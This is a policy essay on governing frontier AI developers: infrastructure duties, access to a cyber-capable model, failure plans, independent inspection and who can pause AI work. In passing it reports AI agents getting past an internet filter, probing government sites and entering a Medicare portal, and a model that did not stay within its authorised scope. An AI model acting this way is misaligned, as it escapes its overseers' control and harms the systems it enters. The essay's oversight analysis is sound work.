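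Separate military models can serve officials whose legitimate requests a public model would refuse. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, presumably because questions about disease can resemble questions about biological weapons. Anthropic and its partners fixed this once they knew. A separate model avoids such refusals and lets the public version keep its safeguards, but it does not limit what the officials do. It also creates another set of weights to protect, with fewer safeguards if they are stolen, and civilian evaluators may never see the model. Permission to help with weapons is no reason for a model to be harder to shut down, so the military version should have to pass the same tests for loss of control as the public one.

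Reports to legislators are the easiest remedy to enact and the easiest to evade. Before designating a supplier under section 3252, the defence secretary must tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that included none of this information. Lin treated the omission as one reason to find the designation unlawful, so the requirement had some force, but only because Anthropic could afford to sue. No outsider could sue over a missing report about a classified weapon. A reporting law could instead automatically cut off a system's funding until the committees certified that the report was complete, and let their own technical staff read it.

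## Setting the duties that come with being infrastructure

The Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI within hours of breaking with Anthropic. A water company or benefits office that has built its work around one model cannot switch so quickly. Legislatures placed special duties on railways, electricity companies and telephone companies because their customers could not easily switch either. Anyone designing an institution to govern AI has to decide when a model has become infrastructure in this sense, and which of those duties would make a catastrophe less likely.

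### A test for infrastructure

American law never had a mechanical test for which businesses counted as utilities. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, describes them as sharing a family resemblance, and the category has included grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths. Utilities usually provide a service that many other activities need, and something limits competition between them, such as the cost of switching. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, add that a bottleneck in the supply of AI can become a single point of failure for the economy. A workable test combines these points by treating a model as infrastructure if many people depend on it, it has few substitutes, and its failure spreads to other services.

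To measure dependence, a regulator can ask what would stop working within a day, and within a week, if the model went offline.

The number of rival suppliers is a poor measure of substitutes, because the rivals may have too little spare capacity. Suppose three developers can each handle 100 units of work and each is handling 85. If one closes, the other two can take on only 30 of its 85 units. The remaining 55, more than a fifth of all the work, would have no supplier.

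Competing AI models can also fail at the same time, because they may depend on the same data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud computing on which these models run. A developer can protect customers from the failure of one cloud by selling its model through several, but a flaw in the model's weights would still affect every customer.

In government, the clearest candidate is the chatbot for America.gov. In September 2026, President Trump ordered that the site give people access to federal services through AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains that the order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year, except tax filing, military services and the intelligence agencies. Each agency keeps its own records and its power to decide cases. Many people may use the chatbot, but it will have substitutes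 as long as agencies keep their own websites and telephone lines. If agencies close those alternatives to save money, the chatbot will pass the whole test.

In business, the figure of almost a billion users in early 2026 does not show how many of them are dependent. Cybersecurity provides better evidence of dependence. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, had about 50 initial users. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The US government wanted the model even while trying to keep Anthropic out of military supply chains. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) describes the talks, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that agencies across the government were clamouring for access. They probably would not have done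 so if they could have bought an equivalent elsewhere.

But Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, so the shortage of substitutes may not last. On this evidence, a few specialised uses of AI were close to being infrastructure in 2026 and most were not. Sitaraman quotes Sam Altman, who sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water", but that is still a forecast. A regulator should therefore apply the test to particular services rather than whole companies, and repeat it every year.

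### What utilities owe their customers

A utility usually has to serve everyone who asks, with limited exceptions. It also has to charge similar customers the same price. Regulators have enforced this by making companies publish their prices and stick to them. Without the equal-price rule, a company could evade the duty to serve by quoting an unwelcome customer a price too high to pay.

Some regulators set the price themselves. Under the usual formula, a company can collect its running costs plus a fair return on its capital. A hypothetical developer with $10 billion in annual running costs, $50 billion of capital and an allowed return of 10% could collect $10 billion plus $5 billion, or $15 billion a year.

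Utilities must also keep their service running, and the law has sometimes barred them from other businesses. Under the Hepburn Act of 1906, American railways could not carry most goods in which they had a stake, because they might favour their own shipments. Narechania and Sitaraman support such bans because they are easy to enforce. A regulator can tell whether a railway owns a coal mine much more easily than whether it treats a rival's coal fairly.

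Their case for applying these duties to AI concerns companies that both sell a model and compete with the businesses that build on it. Such a company could charge these rivals more, copy their products or give its own applications better service. Investors who expect this will not fund the rivals. Competition law offers little help, since the Supreme Court held in 2009 that AT&T had no duty to deal with competitors who needed its lines to sell internet access.

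Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from the businesses that depend on it, and suggest that cloud companies and model developers could be required to serve customers on equal terms. They also suggest a common interface that would let an application switch from OpenAI's model to Google's, much as people can change telephone companies and keep their numbers. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, goes further in *Slippery slop*. She wants Congress to consider breaking up the AI giants and requiring tests and independent supervision.

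A public option is a service that the government provides alongside private ones, such as a public university. A public cloud could restrain private prices, give researchers affordable computing power and serve as a backup if a company failed. Harvard's Ash Center recommends public computing, data and models so that government depends less on a few firms. *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) calls on Democrats to campaign for fair and universal access to AI.

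A government that merely rents computing power from the largest companies and passes it on will make them larger. Narechania and Sitaraman saw this danger in an American plan for a national AI research resource. Lockwood (2024), who works in AI infrastructure, complains in *A critique of the call for public AI* that proposals for public AI often describe the industry as it was six months earlier. This objection is strong against a public frontier model but weaker against a public cloud running older models, which would be good enough for many public services.

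### Do the rules protect incumbents?

Regulation can protect the companies already in an industry. The Vindicator's *Should our federal government regulate artificial intelligence?* (2026) points out that in 40 years the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, never approved a new trunk carrier. Times Leader's *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI* reprints an editorial arguing that new controls would make the top AI companies' status nearly permanent.

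Rules can also slow change. In the 1950s, AT&T forbade customers to use the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing. The federal regulator sided with AT&T in 1955, but a court overruled the regulator the next year. An AI regulator with a duty to protect a reliable service might side with a developer against a harmless add-on.

Narechania and Sitaraman reply that models change quickly but the industry's structure does not, so regulators don't need to wait. They argue that rules on equal treatment and separation helped internet businesses grow by stopping the companies that owned the lines from squeezing them out. They concede in a footnote that regulation can create barriers to entry.

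The airline example is a good argument against letting a regulator decide who may enter a market, but a poor one against rules requiring equal treatment and easy switching, which help new companies. Licences to train dangerous models would raise the same problem as airline licences, so they need a better justification than fairness to customers.

### Duties that reduce existential risk

| Duty | Effect on existential risk | Effect on fairness |
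|---|---|---|
| Serve all comers | Raises it if dangerous capabilities are included | Prevents favouritism |
| Fair prices | Little, and possibly harmful | Prevents overcharging |
| Continuity | Lowers it if customers have a fallback | Protects people who cannot leave |
| Separation | Lowers it where it removes a reason to ignore danger | Protects rival businesses |
| Easy switching | Lowers it by making a pause cheaper | Gives customers a choice |

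Price regulation could do harm because it rewards a company for owning more capital. Suppose a developer is allowed a 10% return and can raise money at 7%. Each extra $10 billion of data centres then earns its owners $300 million a year more than it costs them. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this incentive in 1962. It can lead a power company to build too many power stations, and it would lead an AI developer to acquire more computing power for training. A regulator could reduce the problem by excluding computers used for training from the capital that earns the allowed return.

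A duty of continuity should require a developer to keep the service going, with an older or rival model if necessary. If the law instead required the developer to keep a particular model running, the law would protect that model even after someone found that it was dangerous. A duty to maintain the service would also make it easier to switch off a model others depend on.

Separation would help most in cloud computing. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that lawmakers could make cloud companies liable for what their users do, or let them serve only licensed users, since anyone who misuses AI at scale needs computing power. But Amazon and Google both rent computing power to Anthropic and own shares in it, so reporting a dangerous training run could reduce both their rental income and the value of their shares. If they sold the shares, they would have only the rental income to protect.

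### Who got Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Because the same ability would help an attacker break in, Anthropic gave access to 11 chosen partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

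A duty to serve everyone who asks would have made this impossible. Suppose each organisation with access has a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker use the model. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999<sup>50</sup>, or about 5%, and with 200 it is about 18%. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such capabilities eventually. With that many users, a failure is practically certain, so protection has to come from safeguards on the model itself. In June, Anthropic said that it had not made strong enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that had.

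But the organisations Anthropic chose gained an advantage. JPMorganChase could look for flaws in its systems while competing banks had to wait. Amazon and Google were both partners and shareholders in Anthropic. They also run software that much of the world uses, which is a good reason to include them, but outsiders had to take Anthropic's word that this was why it chose them. UN Today objects that a private company made the decision without a government mandate or international oversight.

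The government soon took part in decisions about access, though not under any published standard. At the end of April the White House opposed a plan to extend access to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that its reasons were security and computing capacity, and that the National Security Agency was already using the model. If computing capacity was short, the government had its own interest in keeping other customers out.

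On 2 June, after working with the government and others for several weeks, Anthropic announced about 150 more partner organisations in over 15 countries. It chose those whose software an attacker could use to cause a catastrophe, and for most of them it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October it introduced three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. This is fairer than choosing partners privately, but Anthropic still writes the conditions and judges the applications.

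A better rule would require the developer to serve everyone who meets published conditions. A public body that does not buy the model could set those conditions, and the developer would have to charge the same price to all customers with the same level of access. Rejected applicants could appeal but would have no access in the meantime. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects of this kind, and such a body could hear the appeals. The conditions should be much tighter for a model that can help design a pathogen, because far fewer people need one and vulnerabilities in the human body can't be patched the way software can.

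### Telephones and nuclear weapons

AT&T's Bell System, a private monopoly with regulated prices, provided most American telephone service for much of the 20th century. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. That May, President Harry Truman asked AT&T to manage Sandia, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Western Electric took over in November and charged the government only its costs, so the company had no direct financial reason to want more weapons.

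AT&T gained powerful support from defence officials, who argued against breaking it up. In 1956 the Justice Department accepted a settlement that let the company keep Western Electric. In return, AT&T had to license its existing patents, mostly without charge, and confine itself to regulated communications and government work. The department later sued again, and in 1981 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, argued that national security required a single network. This time the Justice Department persisted, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984.

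AT&T went on managing Sandia until 1993, so the weapons work evidently did not depend on the monopoly. Sandia was only one of AT&T's defence projects, so it cannot by itself explain the Pentagon's support. Still, the case suggests that when both the public and the armed forces depend on a developer, one government department may protect it from another. An AI law could require the Pentagon to submit any objection to a regulator's decision in writing by a fixed deadline, and leave the decision with the regulator.

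### A military system with civilian users

GPS shows how a military operator can share control. The US armed forces built and still run it, but since 2004 a committee under the deputy secretaries of defence and transportation has coordinated policy. Federal law requires the Pentagon to provide the civilian signal continuously and without charging users directly. This duty matters because much besides navigation depends on the signal. In January 2016 some satellites broadcast a time that was wrong by 13 millionths of a second, which disrupted telecommunications equipment for hours.

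The US armed forces once limited civilian use of GPS, much as Anthropic limited Mythos. They deliberately reduced the accuracy of the civilian signal to about 100 metres and kept a better signal for themselves. But the Coast Guard, then part of the Department of Transportation, broadcast corrections that let ships recover most of the lost accuracy. President Bill Clinton ended the restriction in May 2000, when the armed forces could instead deny the signal in a particular region. A restriction on an AI model will similarly lose its purpose once someone else supplies the same capability.

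The joint committee gives civilian departments a regular place to object before the military changes something they rely on. An AI system that served both hospitals and the armed forces could use the same arrangement. But the committee does not command the GPS satellites, and foreign users have no seat on it, which is partly why Europe built its own system, Galileo. GPS is also much easier to share than AI, because an extra receiver costs the operator nothing and does not give its owner help developing a weapon.

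### Planning for a developer's failure

The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 spread panic through the financial system, and regulators had no good way to close such a firm. Since then, American law has required the largest banks to write resolution plans, often called living wills. Each plan must explain how the bank could fail without a public rescue and without bringing down others. It identifies the services the economy needs, such as payments, and the staff, computer systems and money that would keep them running while the rest of the bank closed.

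Regulators can reject a bank's plan and restrict the bank until it improves the plan. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks, including Wells Fargo. Wells Fargo's second plan also failed, so that December they barred the bank from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank businesses until it corrected the faults.

AI developers could fail too. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* summarises a paper that proposes turning data centres into a public cloud if a crash in AI investment leaves them stranded. A failed developer would also leave behind its model weights, which would be more dangerous than the buildings. Creditors would want the highest price for them, and the staff who guard them might leave once their pay stopped.

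A developer's plan should name a custodian who would take over the weights at once and could not sell them without a regulator's consent. The developer should also set aside money to keep running the services that customers cannot quickly replace. If these cost $20 million a day to run, giving customers 90 days to move would require $1.8 billion, which the developer would have to hold where its creditors could not claim it.

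A forced closure needs different instructions. When a bank fails, regulators want its payments to continue, perhaps under a new owner, but a regulator that closes a developer over a dangerous model wants the model to stop. Customers would then have to move to an older model or a rival's, so they should test the replacement in advance. In 2026 the US government ordered all access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, suspended, so a sudden withdrawal is a realistic case to plan for.

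Officials may not follow their plan in a crisis. Swiss regulators had one for Credit Suisse in March 2023, but the government arranged a takeover by its rival UBS instead. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said following the plan would probably have caused an international financial crisis. Rehearsals would make an AI plan easier to trust. A regulator could require each critical customer to run on its fallback model for one day a year and make the developer correct whatever failed.

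## Arranging inspection that does not depend on the inspected

Australia learned from an OpenAI email that an agent had got into its Medicare portal. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research could examine the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave them access. A government that wants to discover such incidents itself needs inspectors, and it has to decide who appoints and pays them, what they can see, who reads their reports and what happens after a bad one.

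### Choosing, paying and letting in the inspector

In most industries the inspected company picks and pays the inspector, so an inspector who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above. For a random half of 473 factories, auditors were instead assigned by lot and paid a flat fee from a central fund, and a second team repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and their factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Emissions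 are also easier to re-measure than a model's safety. Still, this is unusually direct evidence that who hires the inspector matters, and the arrangement would be simple to copy. Developers would pay a levy to a public body, which would choose the inspectors.

Inspectors need access as well as independence. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. That was one experiment with one model, but it suggests that an inspector with only a customer's access will miss problems.

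An inspector with full access to the weights still could not have found out what went wrong at OpenAI in June and July, when staff saw alerts and let the tests continue. The inspector would have needed the alert logs and the right to question the people on call. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose rigorous outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices.

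Whether to publish the findings is a harder choice. People speak more freely to an inspector who keeps what they say confidential, but courts, legislators and customers cannot act on a report they have not seen.

### Nuclear operators inspecting one another

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant and grades it. INPO does not publish the grades, but the utilities' chief executives hear them at a private annual meeting.

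Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the utilities believed that another serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry. By law, every operator must also help pay if damages from an accident at someone else's reactor exceed the owner's insurance, and the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can read INPO's reports and can close a plant.

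The case of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much INPO needed the regulator. INPO criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

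Plants did improve, with unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical American reactor falling from about seven a year in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, although the NRC was tightening its own rules over the same period. But INPO's teams visited Davis-Besse while the cavity in the reactor's lid was growing and did not find it.

Frontier developers share some of that interest, since a disaster at one would bring restrictions on all. But the utilities of the 1980s were mostly regional monopolies, so they could show one another everything. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see a competitor's trade secrets and might gain from a harsh verdict. It would be safer to have rivals' engineers write the standards and others do the inspecting.

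### Boeing's staff and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

Boeing paid the roughly 1,500 people it had in this scheme and, under a system introduced in 2009, also chose them. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the company. Boeing's representatives certified much of the 737 MAX, which had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. A House committee found in 2020 that four of the employees authorised to represent the FAA had known about this test and that none had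 told the agency. Important FAA officials also did not know that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful in 2016. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

People inside Boeing knew about the pressure on these employees. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. In 2020, Congress changed the law so that the FAA approves each person Boeing chooses and can punish managers who interfere.

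American aviation became extremely safe while relying on delegation, so delegation alone does not explain the crashes. The FAA's mistake was to lose track of which parts of the aircraft were new and dangerous. An AI regulator could reasonably let a developer's staff run routine tests, but it should not let them decide whether a new capability is routine.

### Inspecting the auditors

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so challenging Enron's accounts would have put $52 million a year at risk. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

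Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a sample of the audits. The board is funded by compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers, and it can fine an audit firm or ban it from auditing listed companies. In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, and 39% in 2024, it found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately looks at risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but the findings show that its inspectors are willing to fault auditors.

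The benefits are harder to measure. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that investors responded more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after the inspections began, which suggests they trusted the accounts more.

For more than a decade, China kept the board's inspectors away from audit firms whose clients sold shares in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those clients from American stock exchanges, and in 2022 China let the inspectors in. A country with a large AI market could similarly bar models whose developers refuse inspection.

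### What AI developers face

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called on developers to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI could have seen the alert of 27 June and asked why the test was still running. But the companies can withdraw these promises, perhaps just when an evaluator finds something serious. The external auditors in the White House accord are voluntary too (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Evaluators who share an office with the staff for years may also come to think as they do, so each should serve for a limited period.

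The legal requirements vary widely.

| | Illinois, from 2028 | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector | The developer | The developer, if it wants one | The European Commission |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer | The Commission |
| Access | Whatever is "reasonably necessary" | Whatever the developer grants | Documents, the model and its source code |
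| Who gets the report | The developer, then the state and the public with redactions | The developer | The Commission |
| What can follow | A fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | Nothing automatic | A fine of up to 3% of turnover, or restrictions on the model |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law resembles those of California and New York but is the only one of the three to require an independent audit. The Illinois law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. This prevents a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but the developer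 can still replace an auditor whose report it dislikes the following year.

The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the act, which mostly means following a safety framework the developer wrote itself. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough power to enforce them. This second check is more useful because it could expose the kind of confusion that let OpenAI's tests continue.

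The developer may make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a copy, with redactions to protect trade secrets and security. It must describe and justify what it removes, but the auditor has no duty to say whether the redactions are fair. Anthropic's outline for a federal law would have the evaluator comment on them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Even the state's emergency management agency and attorney general have a right only to a redacted copy. The legislature evidently thought they might get unredacted audits, because another part of the act exempts any in their possession from public records requests. It should have required that they receive them.

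The act also leaves two gaps that matter for existential risk. First, its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so an auditor may have little to say about military use. Second, it is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but most of the incidents the act lists involve death, injury or at least $1 billion in damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a hacking test, and its lawyers could have disputed both conditions well past the 72-hour deadline.

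California has so far regulated AI inspectors without requiring developers to hire them. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the subject, both of which became law on 9 September 2026. *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

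An early version of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to seek certification, which would have been a defence if a user sued over an injury. A later draft softened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and under the final law an audit is only relevant evidence. The change was sensible, because protection from lawsuits is most valuable to companies with something to hide, and certifiers would have competed to be easy to satisfy.

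The second law, whose text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of auditors. From January 2029, only auditors on it may sell audits of compliance with the state's AI laws. They may not check their own work, must keep their evidence for ten years, and must list anything they were unable to examine. But the report goes to the company that paid for it, and the agency investigates an auditor only after receiving a complaint. The company will not complain about a lenient report, and it may be the only one outside the audit firm to read it. The PCAOB, by contrast, checks audits that nobody has complained about.

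The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask the developer to restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, and fine a developer that refuses. But the act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it would probably not have covered the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

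### When does a fine deter?

In September Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. If that unaudited figure is right, the maximum European fine, at 3% of revenue, would be about $2.1 billion.

Suppose OpenAI could sell a new model a month earlier by skipping a required check, and so gain an extra month's revenue, or about $5.8 billion ($70 billion ÷ 12). If 20% of that were profit (an assumption, since OpenAI was still making losses), the company would gain about $1.2 billion. A company that cared only about money would do the check if the $2.1 billion fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, came to more than that gain. The chance of getting caught would therefore have to be above about 56% for the fine to deter it.

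If inspectors caught only one offence in five, the fine would have to be about $5.8 billion, or more than 8% of revenue. The Illinois fine is far too small to matter in this calculation, since at the same assumed margin OpenAI would earn $1 million in less than 40 minutes.

The example probably exaggerates the gain, because OpenAI would keep selling its existing models during the delay. But customers who left for a rival that month might never return. The calculation also leaves out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation, and the possibility that regulators would make it withdraw the model. It treats the company as one person, although the manager who skips the check may have left before the fine arrives. It also leaves out harm to anyone else, which is the reason for having the check.

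The size of the fine is uncertain too. Regulators often impose less than the maximum. The European limit also depends on turnover in the previous financial year, which for a fast-growing company can be much lower than its current rate of sales. If OpenAI's turnover that year had been $20 billion, the limit would be $600 million. That is about half the assumed gain, so the fine would not deter the company even if detection were certain.

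Legislators could raise the fines, but increasing the chance of detection would deter developers more. They could also make release conditional on the check, so that a developer would gain nothing by skipping it.

### Signs that inspection is failing

An inspector who never finds anything wrong deserves suspicion. Suppose inspectors visit five developers a year for four years, and each visit has a 20% chance of involving a serious fault. If the inspectors find and report every such fault, the chance that all 20 reports are clean is 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 1%. A regulator can test its inspectors more directly by having a developer hide a fault and seeing whether the inspectors find it, much as undercover investigators tested airport screeners.

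Faults may also become harder to find even if inspectors stay honest. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. Inspectors who keep using the same methods may therefore miss more faults each year.

Advance notice can also weaken an inspection. From 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired people from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then improved the paperwork for some of those audits before the inspectors came. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the case. An AI developer that knew the date of a visit could tidy its logs or postpone a risky test, which is a good argument for keeping evaluators permanently on site.

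The KPMG affair began with an inspector who took a job at a firm he had inspected. An earlier draft of the law creating California's register would have barred auditors from working for a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The law as passed bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could take one as soon as the audit ends. Financial auditing is stricter. A firm generally cannot audit an American listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year.

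Long bans would make inspectors harder to recruit, because few people understand frontier models well enough to inspect them, and some will refuse the job if it closes off the best-paid work in their field. The prospect of a job in industry also does not always make officials lenient. A 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission found that those who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher, perhaps because toughness advertised their skill. But those lawyers mostly went to firms that defend many companies, whereas an AI inspector might have only four or five possible employers, all of which the inspector has judged. Paying inspectors their full salary during a one-year ban would be worth the expense, which the levy on developers could cover, because they would not be looking for a job with a developer while inspecting it.

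## Deciding who can stop the work

An inspector who finds a dangerous model can do little unless somebody has the authority to stop the work. In 2026, developers and the US government stopped frontier AI work at least six times, for different reasons, and some stoppages were far more disruptive than others.

### What there is to stop

Stopping a training run is usually cheap, because the developer can save the model's weights and resume later from the saved copy. If a run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, a day's pause wastes $4.8 million without affecting customers. The stop can also be urgent, because an agent in training may have software tools and a network connection. The engineer on duty should therefore be able to stop a run alone, even at the risk of a false alarm.

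Stopping internal use is more disruptive, because a developer's staff rely on its newest models to write code and run experiments. A model can escape, or help insiders seize power, even if it is never released to customers. But outsiders can hardly demand that a company stop using a model they don't know exists.

Delaying a release disrupts customers little because they are not yet using the model. The developer loses revenue and perhaps some customers to a rival, but there is usually time to hear both sides. Withdrawing a model that people already use is the most disruptive stop, because they need a replacement at once. Withdrawal is more urgent if someone is already misusing the model.

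### Who stopped what in 2026

| When | What stopped | Who decided | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Use of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The commerce secretary for foreigners, then Anthropic for everyone | Until 1 July |
| 26 June | General release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | A few weeks, by OpenAI's estimate |
| August | Some of OpenAI's training | OpenAI | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run |
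| August | Outside hacking tests and riskier training at Anthropic | Anthropic | Several weeks |
| September | Training, testing and tool use with OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | Open-ended |
| September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Open-ended |

The government did not stop any training, and it restricted internal use only for Anthropic's foreign employees. OpenAI's August pause, which followed the break-in at Hugging Face, affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. Its September pause was much broader. Press Trust of India traced it to an agent in training that got past an internet filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards,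 so OpenAI would judge whether they were good enough.

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the most encouraging of the six cases, because the company gave up a planned product over a test result. But if its leaders had decided to release the model anyway, no outside body would have had clear legal power to overrule them.

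### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do useful safety research.

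The argument is sound for a single company, because if one of five similar developers stops, the other four can still cause a catastrophe. But if all five reason this way, nobody stops, and a pledge to pause would matter most in a close race. Anthropic's August pause shows that the company can still stop work without having promised to, but outsiders have no commitment to hold it to.

A joint pledge would address Anthropic's objection, but competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. Congress could exempt safety agreements, but only those a regulator has approved, so that companies could not use safety as a cover for dividing up the market.

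### Federal review before release

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which invites developers to give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, calls it a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or advance clearance.

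The review addresses only some of the dangers. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury and two security agencies decide which models the review covers, using classified tests of hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen might fall below the threshold for review. A developer that never meant to release a model, as with the prototype in the Hugging Face attack, would have no reason to submit it.

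Within weeks the government was asking for more than early access. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 because the administration was worried about hacking. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened the model to about 20 government-approved companies. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release it without permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*.

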